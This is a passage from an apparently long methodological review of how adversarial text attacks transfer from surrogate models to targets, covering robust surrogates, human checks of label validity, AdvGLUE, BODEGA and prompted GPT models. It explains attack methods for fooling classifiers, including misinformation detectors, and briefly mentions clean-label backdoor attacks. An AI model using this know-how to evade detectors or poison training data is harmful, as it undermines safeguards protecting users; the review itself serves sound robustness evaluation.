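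Yuan and colleagues don't report clean accuracies for their models, so nobody can make this correction from the published figures. The large effects under PWWS probably hold. When a model differs more from the target, more of the target's errors on clean text remain in the sample, and the model looks closer to the base rate than it is. The true effect of tokenisation may therefore be even larger. The GA results are less certain because they differ by only one to five points, and a few points of remaining clean error could easily change their order.

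Errors on clean text are also unlikely to explain the asymmetry. The LSTMs would have to mislabel at least 17% of the clean news stories that BERT gets right, which would be very poor on a task where BERT's accuracy is about 94%.

### Word counts and other simple surrogates

Yuan and colleagues also tried an attack with no neural surrogate. They counted how often each word appears with each label in the training set, and calculated how far that exceeds what chance would predict. Then they replaced words with synonyms associated with the wrong label. In the film reviews, for example, "toilet" is associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones, so the attack changes "toilet" to "bathroom" in a negative review.

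This attack changed up to 30% of the words and never queried the targets. Across the 63 models, it succeeded on 39.6% of AG News texts and 79.0% of film reviews, compared with 69.1% and 92.0% for PWWS attacking each model directly. Substitution rules that the researchers extracted from a group of six neural models did better still, at 69.0% and 87.7%. (In *SEP-Attack*, Liu and colleagues also attack a group of surrogates, and try many different weightings of its members.)

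On film reviews, at least, much of what transfers seems to come from associations between words and labels in the training data, which any classifier trained on that data is likely to learn. However, the counts came from the targets' own training data, and an outsider would have to use similar data instead.

Demontis and colleagues give a more general reason why a simple surrogate can be a good one. Besides the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's, they identify a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They measure it at a given input by retraining the surrogate on different samples of data:

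V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Here ℓ is the surrogate's loss on that input and E is the average over the training samples. A complex model's loss has many small bumps that depend on its particular training examples. An attack that climbs the nearest bump exploits one that the target's loss probably doesn't share. A simpler model has a smoother loss, so attacks built on it follow broader trends.

To test this, they trained targets to tell handwritten 8s from 9s on 5,900 images and surrogates on another 5,900. They used several learning algorithms, each in a simple and a complex version with similar clean accuracy. Attacks made on the simple surrogates transferred better on average, and for each algorithm they tested, the difference was statistically significant over ten repetitions. Attacks transferred about as well when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Alignment between the surrogate's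 and target's gradients also correlated with the ratio of the transferred attack's error to the direct attack's. But calculating alignment requires access to the target, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for choosing a surrogate in advance.

They got similar results with Android malware detectors, which are closer to text classifiers because an app either has a feature or doesn't. The attacker could add up to 30 features but could not remove any.

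Later studies of image classifiers also find that a surrogate's accuracy is a weak predictor of attack success. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that smoothness and gradient similarity correlated with attack success much more strongly than accuracy did. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), attacks made on surrogates from an early stage of training transferred much better than attacks made on the same networks when their loss was lowest. The target's accuracy after the attack was lower when its gradients were more similar to the surrogate's, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.84.

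Recent evidence from outside image classification is mixed. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, the target and dataset mattered more than the surrogate. Attacks using three very different surrogates had success rates of 0.48 to 0.57 for one combination of language model and dataset, and 0.29 to 0.40 for another. But *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found that BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) worked about equally well as surrogates for one another, while an LSTM was generally a worse surrogate for all three. The surrogate in that study helped the attacker choose which training texts to tamper with, so the finding may not apply to perturbed test texts.

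### The dispute over robust surrogates

Image researchers disagree about whether hardening a surrogate, by training it on perturbed images, makes its attacks transfer better. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, find that hardening improves transfer to both ordinary and hardened targets. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, find that a hardened surrogate is the better choice only when the target is also hardened, and an ordinary surrogate is better otherwise.

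Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy after the attack, which was lowest, at 13.2%, when both models were hardened. They conclude that hardened models share a particular weakness. But hardening also lowers clean accuracy. Their detailed results give each target's clean accuracy on the same 2,000 images, so the drops in accuracy can be calculated. The last column gives the drops that Fenaux and colleagues found on ImageNet, averaged over nine attacks, with a moderately robust model as the hardened surrogate.

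| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy (Awad) | After attack (Awad) | Drop in points (Awad) | Drop in points (Fenaux) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Hardened | 64.3% | 13.2% | 51.2 | 4.2 |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 51.7 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 45.4 | 33.2 |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 64.3% | 48.1% | 16.2 | 1.7 |

Attacks built with the hardened surrogates of Awad and colleagues lowered accuracy by the same number of percentage points on hardened and unhardened targets. But hardened targets lost a larger share of their clean accuracy, 80% against 66%. The case for a shared weakness therefore depends on the measure used, and it looks stronger than it is from the raw accuracies alone.

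Both studies found that hardened surrogates work better against hardened targets. *RobustBlack* (2024) also found this, with an average gain of 6.4 points, but found that they did worse against an ordinary target. Its explanation is that hardening removes the easy weak spots, so an attack on a hardened surrogate has to find others, which a hardened target is more likely to share.

The studies disagree about ordinary targets, most likely because they used different perturbation sizes and degrees of hardening. Awad and colleagues let the attack change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, but hardened their models only against changes of up to 2. On ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues allowed changes of up to 4 and took their hardened models from a public benchmark that tests robustness at that size.

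Two other studies fit this explanation. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that slightly hardened surrogates transfer much better than ordinary ones when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a limit of 16, combined with counting any wrong label as a success, can overestimate transfer. LGV, one of the nine attacks Fenaux and colleagues tested, was an exception to their results. It keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, which they think undoes some of the hardening. With the moderately robust surrogate, LGV raised the error of ordinary targets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by 86 points, compared with an average of 21 across all nine attacks.

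Apart from whether the surrogate was hardened, its degree of robustness didn't predict transfer to hardened targets. Fenaux and colleagues attacked ten CIFAR-10 surrogates that ranged from barely to highly robust, and the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack.

Evaluators who test a hardened target only with ordinary surrogates are likely to underestimate the risk. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate raised the error of hardened targets by 4.6 points, while the best from a hardened surrogate raised it by 17.2 points.

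## Human checks and fixed adversarial test sets, 2020 to 2023

All of these transfer rates are calculated on the assumption that a perturbed text keeps its original label. If an attack has changed the label, the evaluation can count a correct answer as an error. This makes the target's measured accuracy on perturbed text uncertain, but doesn't affect its accuracy on clean text. From 2020, several research groups had people read the perturbed texts to measure how often the label had changed.

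### Correcting a transfer rate

Suppose an attack makes the surrogate misclassify 100 texts that the target labelled correctly before they were perturbed. The target mislabels 40 of the perturbed versions, so the conditional transfer rate is 40%. Readers then check those 40 texts and find that 15 no longer fit the original label, which leaves 25 genuine errors.

Dividing 25 by 100 would be a mistake, because the 15 invalid texts would then count as texts on which the attack failed. They have to leave the denominator too, which gives 25/85, or 29.4%. But the readers also need to check the other 60 texts, which the evaluation marked as correct. If one of those has lost its original label, the target got credit for an answer that no longer fits the text. Suppose the readers find 10 of these:

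Corrected transfer rate = (40 − 15) / (100 − 15 − 10) = 25/75 = 33.3%

The result depends heavily on how many there are.

| Invalid texts among the 60 marked correct | Valid texts left | Corrected transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 29.4% |
| 10 | 75 | 33.3% |
| 20 | 65 | 38.5% |
| 30 | 55 | 45.5% |

The correction lowers the rate only if invalid texts are more common among the target's errors (15 of 40, or 37.5%) than among the answers marked correct. This is likely with a good target, because its label should change when an edit changes the text's meaning. If the target's output barely depends on the edited words, the correction could raise the rate.

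The evaluator needs both the readers' label and the target's label for each text, not just the total number of invalid texts an attack produces. If 25 of the 100 are invalid and nobody knows which, there could be anywhere from 15 to 40 genuine errors, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 20.0% to 53.3%.

### Readers' labels for perturbed reviews

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, studied both label validity and transfer for the same attacks. They ran six attacks on three older sentiment classifiers and tuned each attack to bring a classifier down to roughly the same accuracy, so that they could compare the quality of the texts fairly. Crowd workers then judged texts from the three best attacks, made from Yelp reviews of at most 50 words. For each attack and accuracy level there were 50 texts, and workers could answer "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell".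 These are the results at the strongest level, where the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 96.8% to about 75%:

| Texts | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

HotFlip and TYC both use the classifier's gradients to choose replacement words. TYC has no built-in check on whether the new word means the same as the old one, while TextFooler has several.

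Xu and colleagues also gave the perturbed texts to a BERT classifier. TYC's texts fooled it most and TextFooler's least, the reverse of their order in the table. They attribute TextFooler's poor transfer to the fact that it stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, which is plausible. But only a third of TYC's texts still had their original sentiment, so many of BERT's "errors" on them may have been correct answers. Readers can't separate the two explanations using the published figures, which don't include BERT's answers on the texts that people read.

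When HotFlip could change only one word, 44% of its texts kept their sentiment, compared with 57% at the stronger level, where it could change more. With 50 texts in each group, the difference could be chance, but it makes sense because a single-word swap is most likely to succeed if it reverses the review's sentiment.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study, with 378 readers. They used nine word-based attacks with default settings against DistilBERT sentiment classifiers, and selected 3,168 successful adversarial texts of up to 50 words. Each reader labelled five of these and five unaltered texts, mixed together. Readers' labels matched the dataset's for 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the perturbed ones.

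| Attack | Readers gave the original label |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |
| No attack | 88.8% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues say that readers would put 28.14% of the perturbed texts in a different class. However, readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points. How many invalid texts this implies depends on what the attacks did to them. Let v be the share of perturbed texts that are still valid, and assume that readers are as reliable on those as on unaltered texts. If every invalid text has its sentiment fully reversed, then

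0.8878v + 0.1122(1 − v) = 0.7186

and v is 78%, so 22% are invalid. If invalid texts are instead so muddled that readers guess, 0.5 replaces 0.1122 and the invalid share is 44%. For BAE and CLARE, the same calculation gives 43% or 86%.

The four attacks at the bottom of the list did not differ significantly from unaltered text, but with only about 210 judgments per attack, a real drop of four or five points could easily have been missed. TextFooler's 85.9% is consistent with the 92% agreement that Jin and colleagues reported for film reviews, though Xu and colleagues found a larger effect on Yelp. PWWS, which Yuan and colleagues used to compare 63 surrogates, did noticeably worse than TextFooler, so its transfer rates on film reviews probably include more correct answers counted as errors.

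Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and validity, so limiting the number of changed words may do little to preserve the label.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), readers rated sentiment from 1 to 5, which can reveal that an edit has weakened a review without reversing it. They rated texts from both successful and unsuccessful attempts to fool the classifier. Many reader studies cover only the successful attempts, but a correction for a direct attack would also require the unsuccessful ones.

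### Changed meaning and changed labels

A perturbation can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. "A dull film" and "a noisy film" are different complaints, but a sentiment classifier should probably label both negative. Studies that check whether meaning is preserved therefore use a stricter test than is necessary for measuring a transfer rate.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, applied this stricter test to TextFooler and a genetic attack. Readers compared each original with its perturbed version and rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. One TextFooler failure changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy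 motorbike", which also changes the sentiment. Another changed "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction", whose sentiment is unclear.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" then introduced TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but has stricter limits. Based on readers' ratings of how well meaning was preserved, TFAdjusted requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new sentence. A grammar checker must also find no new errors. With these limits, the readers' average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply.

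| Dataset | TextFooler's success rate | TFAdjusted's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in the success rate came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, the rate rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing the grammar check hardly changed it.

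The strict limits presumably reject many texts that would have kept their label, so the share of TextFooler's successes that were invalid is probably below 80%. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as consistently as unaltered ones. TextFooler's success rate therefore overestimates how often BERT makes genuine errors, and TFAdjusted's probably underestimates it. The strict limits also leave a much smaller sample for a transfer test. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 perturbed texts that fooled the classifier, and TFAdjusted produced only 825.

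Morris and colleagues also used the two sets of limits to compare search methods. The TextFooler paper had reported higher success rates than those of the genetic attack, but that advantage came from allowing looser edits. Under identical limits, the genetic search did slightly better, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

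### BODEGA and similarity scores

Readers are expensive, and evaluators often use automatic similarity scores instead. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, made such scores part of the result itself. Their benchmark, BODEGA, tests attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. It has four tasks with two labels each: spotting articles from highly partisan news sources, propaganda, claims that the evidence refutes, and rumors on Twitter. Each perturbed text gets the score

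BODEGA score = label change × semantic similarity × character similarity

Label change is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and L is the length of the longer text. The attack's final score is the average over all texts, with failures counted as zero.

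A combined score avoids having to choose a similarity threshold, which is hard to do fairly across tasks, but very different attacks can get nearly the same score. On partisan news, BAE scores 0.36 and PWWS 0.37. BAE changed 60% of the decisions, and its successful attacks had an average semantic similarity of 0.61. PWWS changed 79%, with an average similarity of 0.48. An evaluator who wants to know how often a classifier fails needs the separate figures, which the paper reports.

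None of the three factors measures whether the label still applies. In one example from the fact-checking task, the evidence describes *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film, and the attack changes the claim from "1986" to "1987". That is one character in more than 200, so character similarity is above 0.99. The evidence now refutes the claim, so the classifier was right to change its decision.

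To see how common such cases are, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task, all made by BERT-Attack against a BiLSTM. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those were rumors, five were fact-checking texts, one was a news article and none were propaganda. A changed sentence matters less in a long article than in a short claim, whose label can depend on one number. Because these were the highest-scoring texts, the share is probably higher among the rest.

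Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) report in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* that automatic measures matched human judgment poorly in a shared competition that extended BODEGA. Morris (2020) argues in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that some apparently successful attacks expose flaws in the model that checks validity, not in the classifier under attack. An attack that searches thousands of edits tends to find edits that the checking model wrongly approves.

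### Newer classifiers in BODEGA

Przybyła and colleagues also asked whether classifiers built on newer language models resist attacks better. A revised version of their paper compares a BiLSTM, BERT and two sizes of Gemma, a generative model that Google released in 2024. The table gives the score of the best attack on each classifier, measured only on misinformation that the classifier had correctly detected. Higher scores mean a more vulnerable classifier.

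| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumors | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Both Gemma models were more vulnerable than BERT on three of the four tasks, and on fact checking, attacks on the larger one scored 27% higher than attacks on BERT. The BiLSTM, the oldest design, was the most vulnerable on all four tasks. Newer models were therefore not consistently easier to attack, but higher clean accuracy did not bring more robustness.

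The result is weaker in BODEGA's other setting, which uses all the texts and counts any changed decision, even one that corrects a mistake. There, the larger Gemma scored above BERT on fact checking (0.58 against 0.53) and slightly above it on rumors (0.21 against 0.20), but below it on propaganda and well below on partisan news. A score can also be higher because the successful texts were more similar to the originals, not because there were more of them. Since every attack was made directly against the classifier it was tested on, the scores don't measure whether Gemma is more or less vulnerable to transferred attacks.

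### How AdvGLUE was built

Most attacks generate new texts for each model, so a full evaluation needs new human checks each time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, instead collected perturbed texts once, had people check most of them, and offered the result as a fixed test for any model. The benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The five tasks are sentiment (SST-2), recognizing duplicate questions (QQP) and three inference tasks (MNLI, QNLI and RTE).

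It draws on 14 attack methods:

- Five change words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger, SememePSO, and CompAttack, which combines several kinds of change.
- Three rewrite sentences: SCPN, T3 and AdvFever.
- Two add distractions, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true".
- Four supply examples that people wrote or built from templates.

The word and sentence attacks needed surrogate models, so Wang and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept a text made against one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two. They then dropped word-level texts with more than 15% of the words changed, and kept only the sentence-level texts most similar to their originals.

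Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text. To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 practice examples correctly. A text was kept if at least four of the five workers gave it its original label.

About 10% of the generated texts were kept. The paper's breakdown doesn't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of them either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The table tracks 100 word-level texts that fooled the surrogate they were made against, averaged over the five attacks.

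| Task | Fooled all three surrogates | Also within the word limit | Also passed by readers | Readers' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 38 | 22 | 10 | 47% |
| MNLI | 59 | 19 | 6 | 29% |
| RTE | 44 | 23 | 10 | 42% |
| QNLI | 36 | 18 | 5 | 30% |
| QQP | 49 | 15 | 5 | 32% |

Readers did not see 77% to 85% of the texts, because those had failed to transfer or had too many changed words. Readers approved 29% to 47% of the rest.

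Even that overstates the damage, because the four-out-of-five rule is strict. Individual qualified workers were right on 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 texts and 80.4% of unaltered MNLI texts. If their mistakes are independent, at least four of five would be right on about 91% of the SST-2 texts but only 75% of the MNLI texts, so about a quarter of valid MNLI texts would fail the rule.

AdvGLUE's readers passed only 37% of the TextFooler texts for SST-2, far below the 91% expected for unaltered text. That also looks low next to the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label 85.9% of the time. The main difference is probably that AdvGLUE's readers saw only texts that had fooled three models. If an edit changes a text's true label, every good model should give the new label and be marked wrong, so keeping only texts that fool several models raises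 the share of invalid ones. This supports the assumption that invalid texts are more common among a target's errors than among its correct answers.

TextBugger, which makes typos, did much better. Readers passed 78% of its SST-2 texts, presumably because they can still read "fo01ish" as "foolish" but can't recover the original word from a wrong synonym.

### ELECTRA's fall from 93.16 to 41.69

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on the finished AdvGLUE set. In the best-known result, ELECTRA-Large, which was not one of the surrogates, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. RoBERTa-Large, shown for comparison, has the same design as one of the surrogates but was trained separately.

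| Task | ELECTRA on GLUE | ELECTRA on AdvGLUE | RoBERTa on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.1 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| MNLI | 90.7 | 17.4 | 45.2 |
| RTE | 90.3 | 23.0 | 45.4 |
| QNLI | 95.2 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 92.6 | 61.4 | 57.1 |
| Average score | 93.16 | 41.69 | 50.21 |

(The MNLI figures for AdvGLUE average its two test sets, and the average scores on AdvGLUE also take in a second measure for QQP.)

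The 51.47-point difference compares scores on different texts, so it is not an accuracy drop in the sense used for transfer tests. The GLUE score covers ordinary test texts, while AdvGLUE contains perturbed versions of some of them and examples that have no clean version. ELECTRA makes so few errors on GLUE that this mismatch probably explains only a small part of the difference, but measuring that part would require ELECTRA's accuracy on the originals of the perturbed texts.

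Over a third of the test set also doesn't involve surrogates. Of its 4,978 texts, 1,013 contain added distractions and 747 are human-written or template examples. Wang and colleagues considered these texts already valid and did not apply the transfer filter or the new round of human checks to them. These texts are also harder than the rest. ELECTRA scored between 43% and 48% on the word-level attacks, but 33% on distractions and 27% on examples from ANLI, a set that people wrote to fool inference models. The average score therefore mixes transferred attacks with tests of reasoning and reading.

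Critics of such benchmarks had warned that a model could score highest just by making different errors from the surrogates. Wang and colleagues reply that ELECTRA scores lower than RoBERTa even though RoBERTa is related to two of the surrogates, so the texts must expose weaknesses that models share. ELECTRA's low scores on word-level texts support this. But its lower average comes entirely from MNLI and RTE, and on the other three tasks it does about as well as RoBERTa or better. Results from one model that is not closely related to the surrogates also aren't enough to show that the set is fair to all such models.

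### Selection by transfer

The error rate on AdvGLUE does not estimate how often an ordinary attack transfers. Suppose an attack fools surrogate A on 1,000 texts, and 200 of these also fool surrogates B and C. If a new target, D, gets 160 of those 200 wrong and 140 of the other 800, its error rate is 80% on the 200 texts but 30% on all 1,000.

| Texts | Number | Target D wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
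| Fooled A, B and C | 200 | 160 | 80.0% |
| Fooled A but not both B and C | 800 | 140 | 17.5% |
| All texts that fooled A | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% |

On a benchmark made from the first row, D would fail 80% of the time, while an attacker who used A as a surrogate and sent D every text that fooled A would succeed 30% of the time. The 80% failure rate establishes that D shares weaknesses with the three surrogates, but not how common those weaknesses are, because the benchmark excludes the texts that didn't transfer.

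The same selection helps explain why ELECTRA scored below chance. Random guessing would get about a third of MNLI's three-label examples right and half of RTE's, but ELECTRA got 17% and 23%. If the odd text had only made its predictions random, its accuracy would have been close to chance. Scoring lower requires text that pushes predictions toward particular wrong answers, and the filter kept texts that had already caused three models to answer wrongly.

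AdvGLUE's filtering statistics are closer to an ordinary transfer rate than its headline scores are. Between 36% and 59% of the word-level texts that fooled one surrogate also fooled both of the others. These figures probably overstate transfer to an unrelated model, because they include invalid texts and two of the three surrogates are based on RoBERTa. But they may also understate transfer to a single model, because fooling two models at once is harder than fooling one.

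### Fixed sets as models change

Testing another model on an existing fixed set takes one query per text and no new human checks, whereas BERT-Attack needed an average of 910 queries per partisan news article in BODEGA. Every target also gets the same texts, so a difference between two models can't come from a search that happened to go better against one of them. On the fixed set AdvGLUE, for example, SMART, a training method meant to make models more robust, raised RoBERTa's score from 50.21 to 53.71 but lowered BERT's from 33.68 to 30.29.

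Repeatable tests are especially useful for models that change without notice, because reusing the same texts lets researchers distinguish a change in the model from a change in the attack. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) used fixed adversarial texts, including AdvGLUE's, to compare successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. The study, which has since grown to include later models, also retested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from January 2024. New versions were not consistently more robust. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse on misclassification than both the version before it and the one after. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

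But scores on a fixed set become harder to interpret as models change. AdvGLUE's surrogates are BERT and RoBERTa, and in the transfer experiments with text classifiers, attacks were weaker when the target's tokeniser or design differed from the surrogate's. A new model that scores higher may be more robust, or it may have less in common with models from 2018 and 2019. Newer sets such as AdvGLUE++ use more recent surrogates, which only postpones the problem.

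Test texts can also end up in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by releasing only about a tenth of AdvGLUE and keeping the rest on a server where researchers upload their models. This protects the perturbed texts but not their originals, which come, with their labels, from GLUE's public development sets. A model that has memorized an original review and its label might label the perturbed version correctly from memory. Outsiders can't upload a model that its owner offers only as an online service, so they have to test it on the public part, which has only 738 texts, 81 of them for RTE, and has been online since 2021.

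An evaluator could check for contamination by using the same attacks, surrogates and filters on newly written texts. If the target does much better on the old set than on the new one, memorization is a likely reason.

Even an uncontaminated fixed set contains no attack aimed at the target. A low score is evidence of weakness if the labels are valid, but a high score only means that the target resists these particular texts. After a high score on AdvGLUE, an evaluator still needs to attack the target directly to learn how vulnerable it is.

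## Large language models as targets, 2023 to 2026

Most of the targets so far were classifiers trained for one task, with one output per label. A large language model can do the same tasks from a prompt, which is a written instruction to choose one label from a list. The model replies in text, and a program turns the reply into a label. The formulas for accuracy drop and transfer still apply, but the evaluator also has to decide which prompt to use, what counts as an answer, and how many times to query the model.

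### The prompt as part of the target

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DECODINGTRUST*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the texts of AdvGLUE, the human-checked set that some of the same researchers had built against BERT and RoBERTa. They tried a short prompt, a prompt with a longer task description, and a prompt that warned of typos, grammar errors and swapped synonyms. These are GPT-3.5's results on QQP, the task of recognizing duplicate questions:

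| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on AdvGLUE | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 85.4% | 82.0% | 3.4 |
| Longer description | 61.1% | 56.2% | 4.9 |
| Warning | 79.6% | 73.0% | 6.6 |

The choice of prompt affects accuracy far more than the attack does here. Measuring clean accuracy with the short prompt and perturbed accuracy with the longer one would show a drop of 29.3 points, 24.4 of them due to the prompt. A poor prompt also inflates the raw transfer rate, because GPT-3.5 mislabels 39% of the clean questions with the longer prompt.

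A prompted target is therefore a model together with a prompt, and the evaluator should publish both. Choosing the prompt for its clean accuracy makes sense, and *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) did this for each of its models and tasks. But the evaluator should choose the prompt using texts outside the test set, before seeing any results on perturbed text. Otherwise the evaluator could easily pick, even unintentionally, the prompt that gives the largest drop in accuracy.

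### Replies that match no label

A trained classifier always outputs one of its labels, but a language model can give other answers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, while GPT-4 often called its sentiment "neutral", which was not an option in the prompt. Either reply can be reasonable when the sentence is damaged.

How researchers count such replies can change a transfer rate considerably. In the earlier worked example, 660 perturbed texts fooled the surrogate and had clean versions that the target labelled correctly. Suppose a prompted target now labels 480 of the 660 correctly and 120 wrongly, and gives no readable label for the other 60.

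| Treatment of the 60 missing answers | Calculation | Conditional transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 180/660 | 27.3% |
| Leave them out | 120/600 | 20.0% |
| Count them as resisted attacks | 120/660 | 18.2% |

Scoring the 60 missing answers as errors makes the transfer rate 1.5 times the share of texts that received a wrong label. This score is right for some purposes. For example, if a spam filter lets through every message that gets no readable label, the attacker has succeeded 180 times. But a reply that the text is unclear is poor evidence that the target shares the surrogate's weakness. Leaving out the 60 texts can also bias the rate, because they are probably among the harder ones. It is safest to publish the counts of right, wrong and missing answers for the clean texts, the perturbed texts and the random-change control.

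The AdvGLUE results for GPT-3.5, averaged over all tasks, show how much this can matter in practice:

| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on AdvGLUE | Drop (points) | Missing answers, clean | Missing answers, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.1% | 67.4% | 11.8 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Longer description | 74.2% | 63.2% | 11.0 | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Warning | 78.5% | 64.1% | 14.4 | 2.6% | 9.8% |

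GPT-3.5 seems less robust with the warning, losing 14.4 points of accuracy compared with 11.8 for the short prompt. However, the warning also leads to many more missing answers on perturbed text. If the published accuracies count missing answers as errors, excluding them throughout gives drops of roughly 9.6 points with the warning and 11.2 with the short prompt. GPT-3.5 may therefore have done slightly better with the warning on the texts it labelled.

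Some answers are counted as missing because the program that reads the replies fails to recognize them. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompts came from the scoring. Rigid matching rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, had similar problems. It always yields a label, so no answers are missing, but the label may differ from the one the model would have written. Evaluators should read a sample of the rejected replies to both clean and perturbed texts, because a program that fails more often on perturbed text lowers measured accuracy there even when the model answers correctly.

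### Repeated runs and changing versions

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same text can get different labels on different runs. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, though the output of hosted models can still vary slightly.

This variation can be mistaken for attack success. Suppose a target labels a certain kind of clean text correctly 98% of the time. If an evaluator sends each text ten times unchanged and counts any wrong answer as a success, the measured attack success rate will be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Even with a single try, the target will have labeled some of the clean texts correctly by chance, and would get them wrong on a second run without any perturbation.

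The remedy is a control that resends each unchanged text as many times as the attack gets to try. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sent every unchanged request eight times, close to the average of about 7.6 perturbed versions its attacks produced per text. On the surrogate, the model the attacks were built against, the attacks caused errors on more texts than the reruns did in all 16 groups of data. The paper reports this control for the surrogate, but targets also need one, since some may be less stable.

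Hosted models also change when their owners update them, as the weekly retests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed. Wang and colleagues therefore used fixed versions from March 1 and March 14, 2023. An evaluator should record the dated version and mix clean and perturbed texts in the same session. If months pass between the two measurements, the evaluator could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of an attack.

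### AdvGLUE++ and its three surrogates

GPT-4 lost only about nine points on AdvGLUE, whose surrogates were much older models. To obtain harder texts, Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE++ by running five word-level attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, against three open language models as surrogates: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B (a further-trained version of Vicuna). These models have no separate output for each label, so the attacks used the probabilities the models assigned to the label words after a prompt.

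The surrogates were not entirely independent of the targets. Alpaca's developers trained it on data collected by prompting GPT-3.5, and Vicuna's developers used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT. The surrogates probably resembled the targets somewhat as a result, although neither group trained its model to copy a target on these particular tasks, unlike He and colleagues, who did this with BERT.

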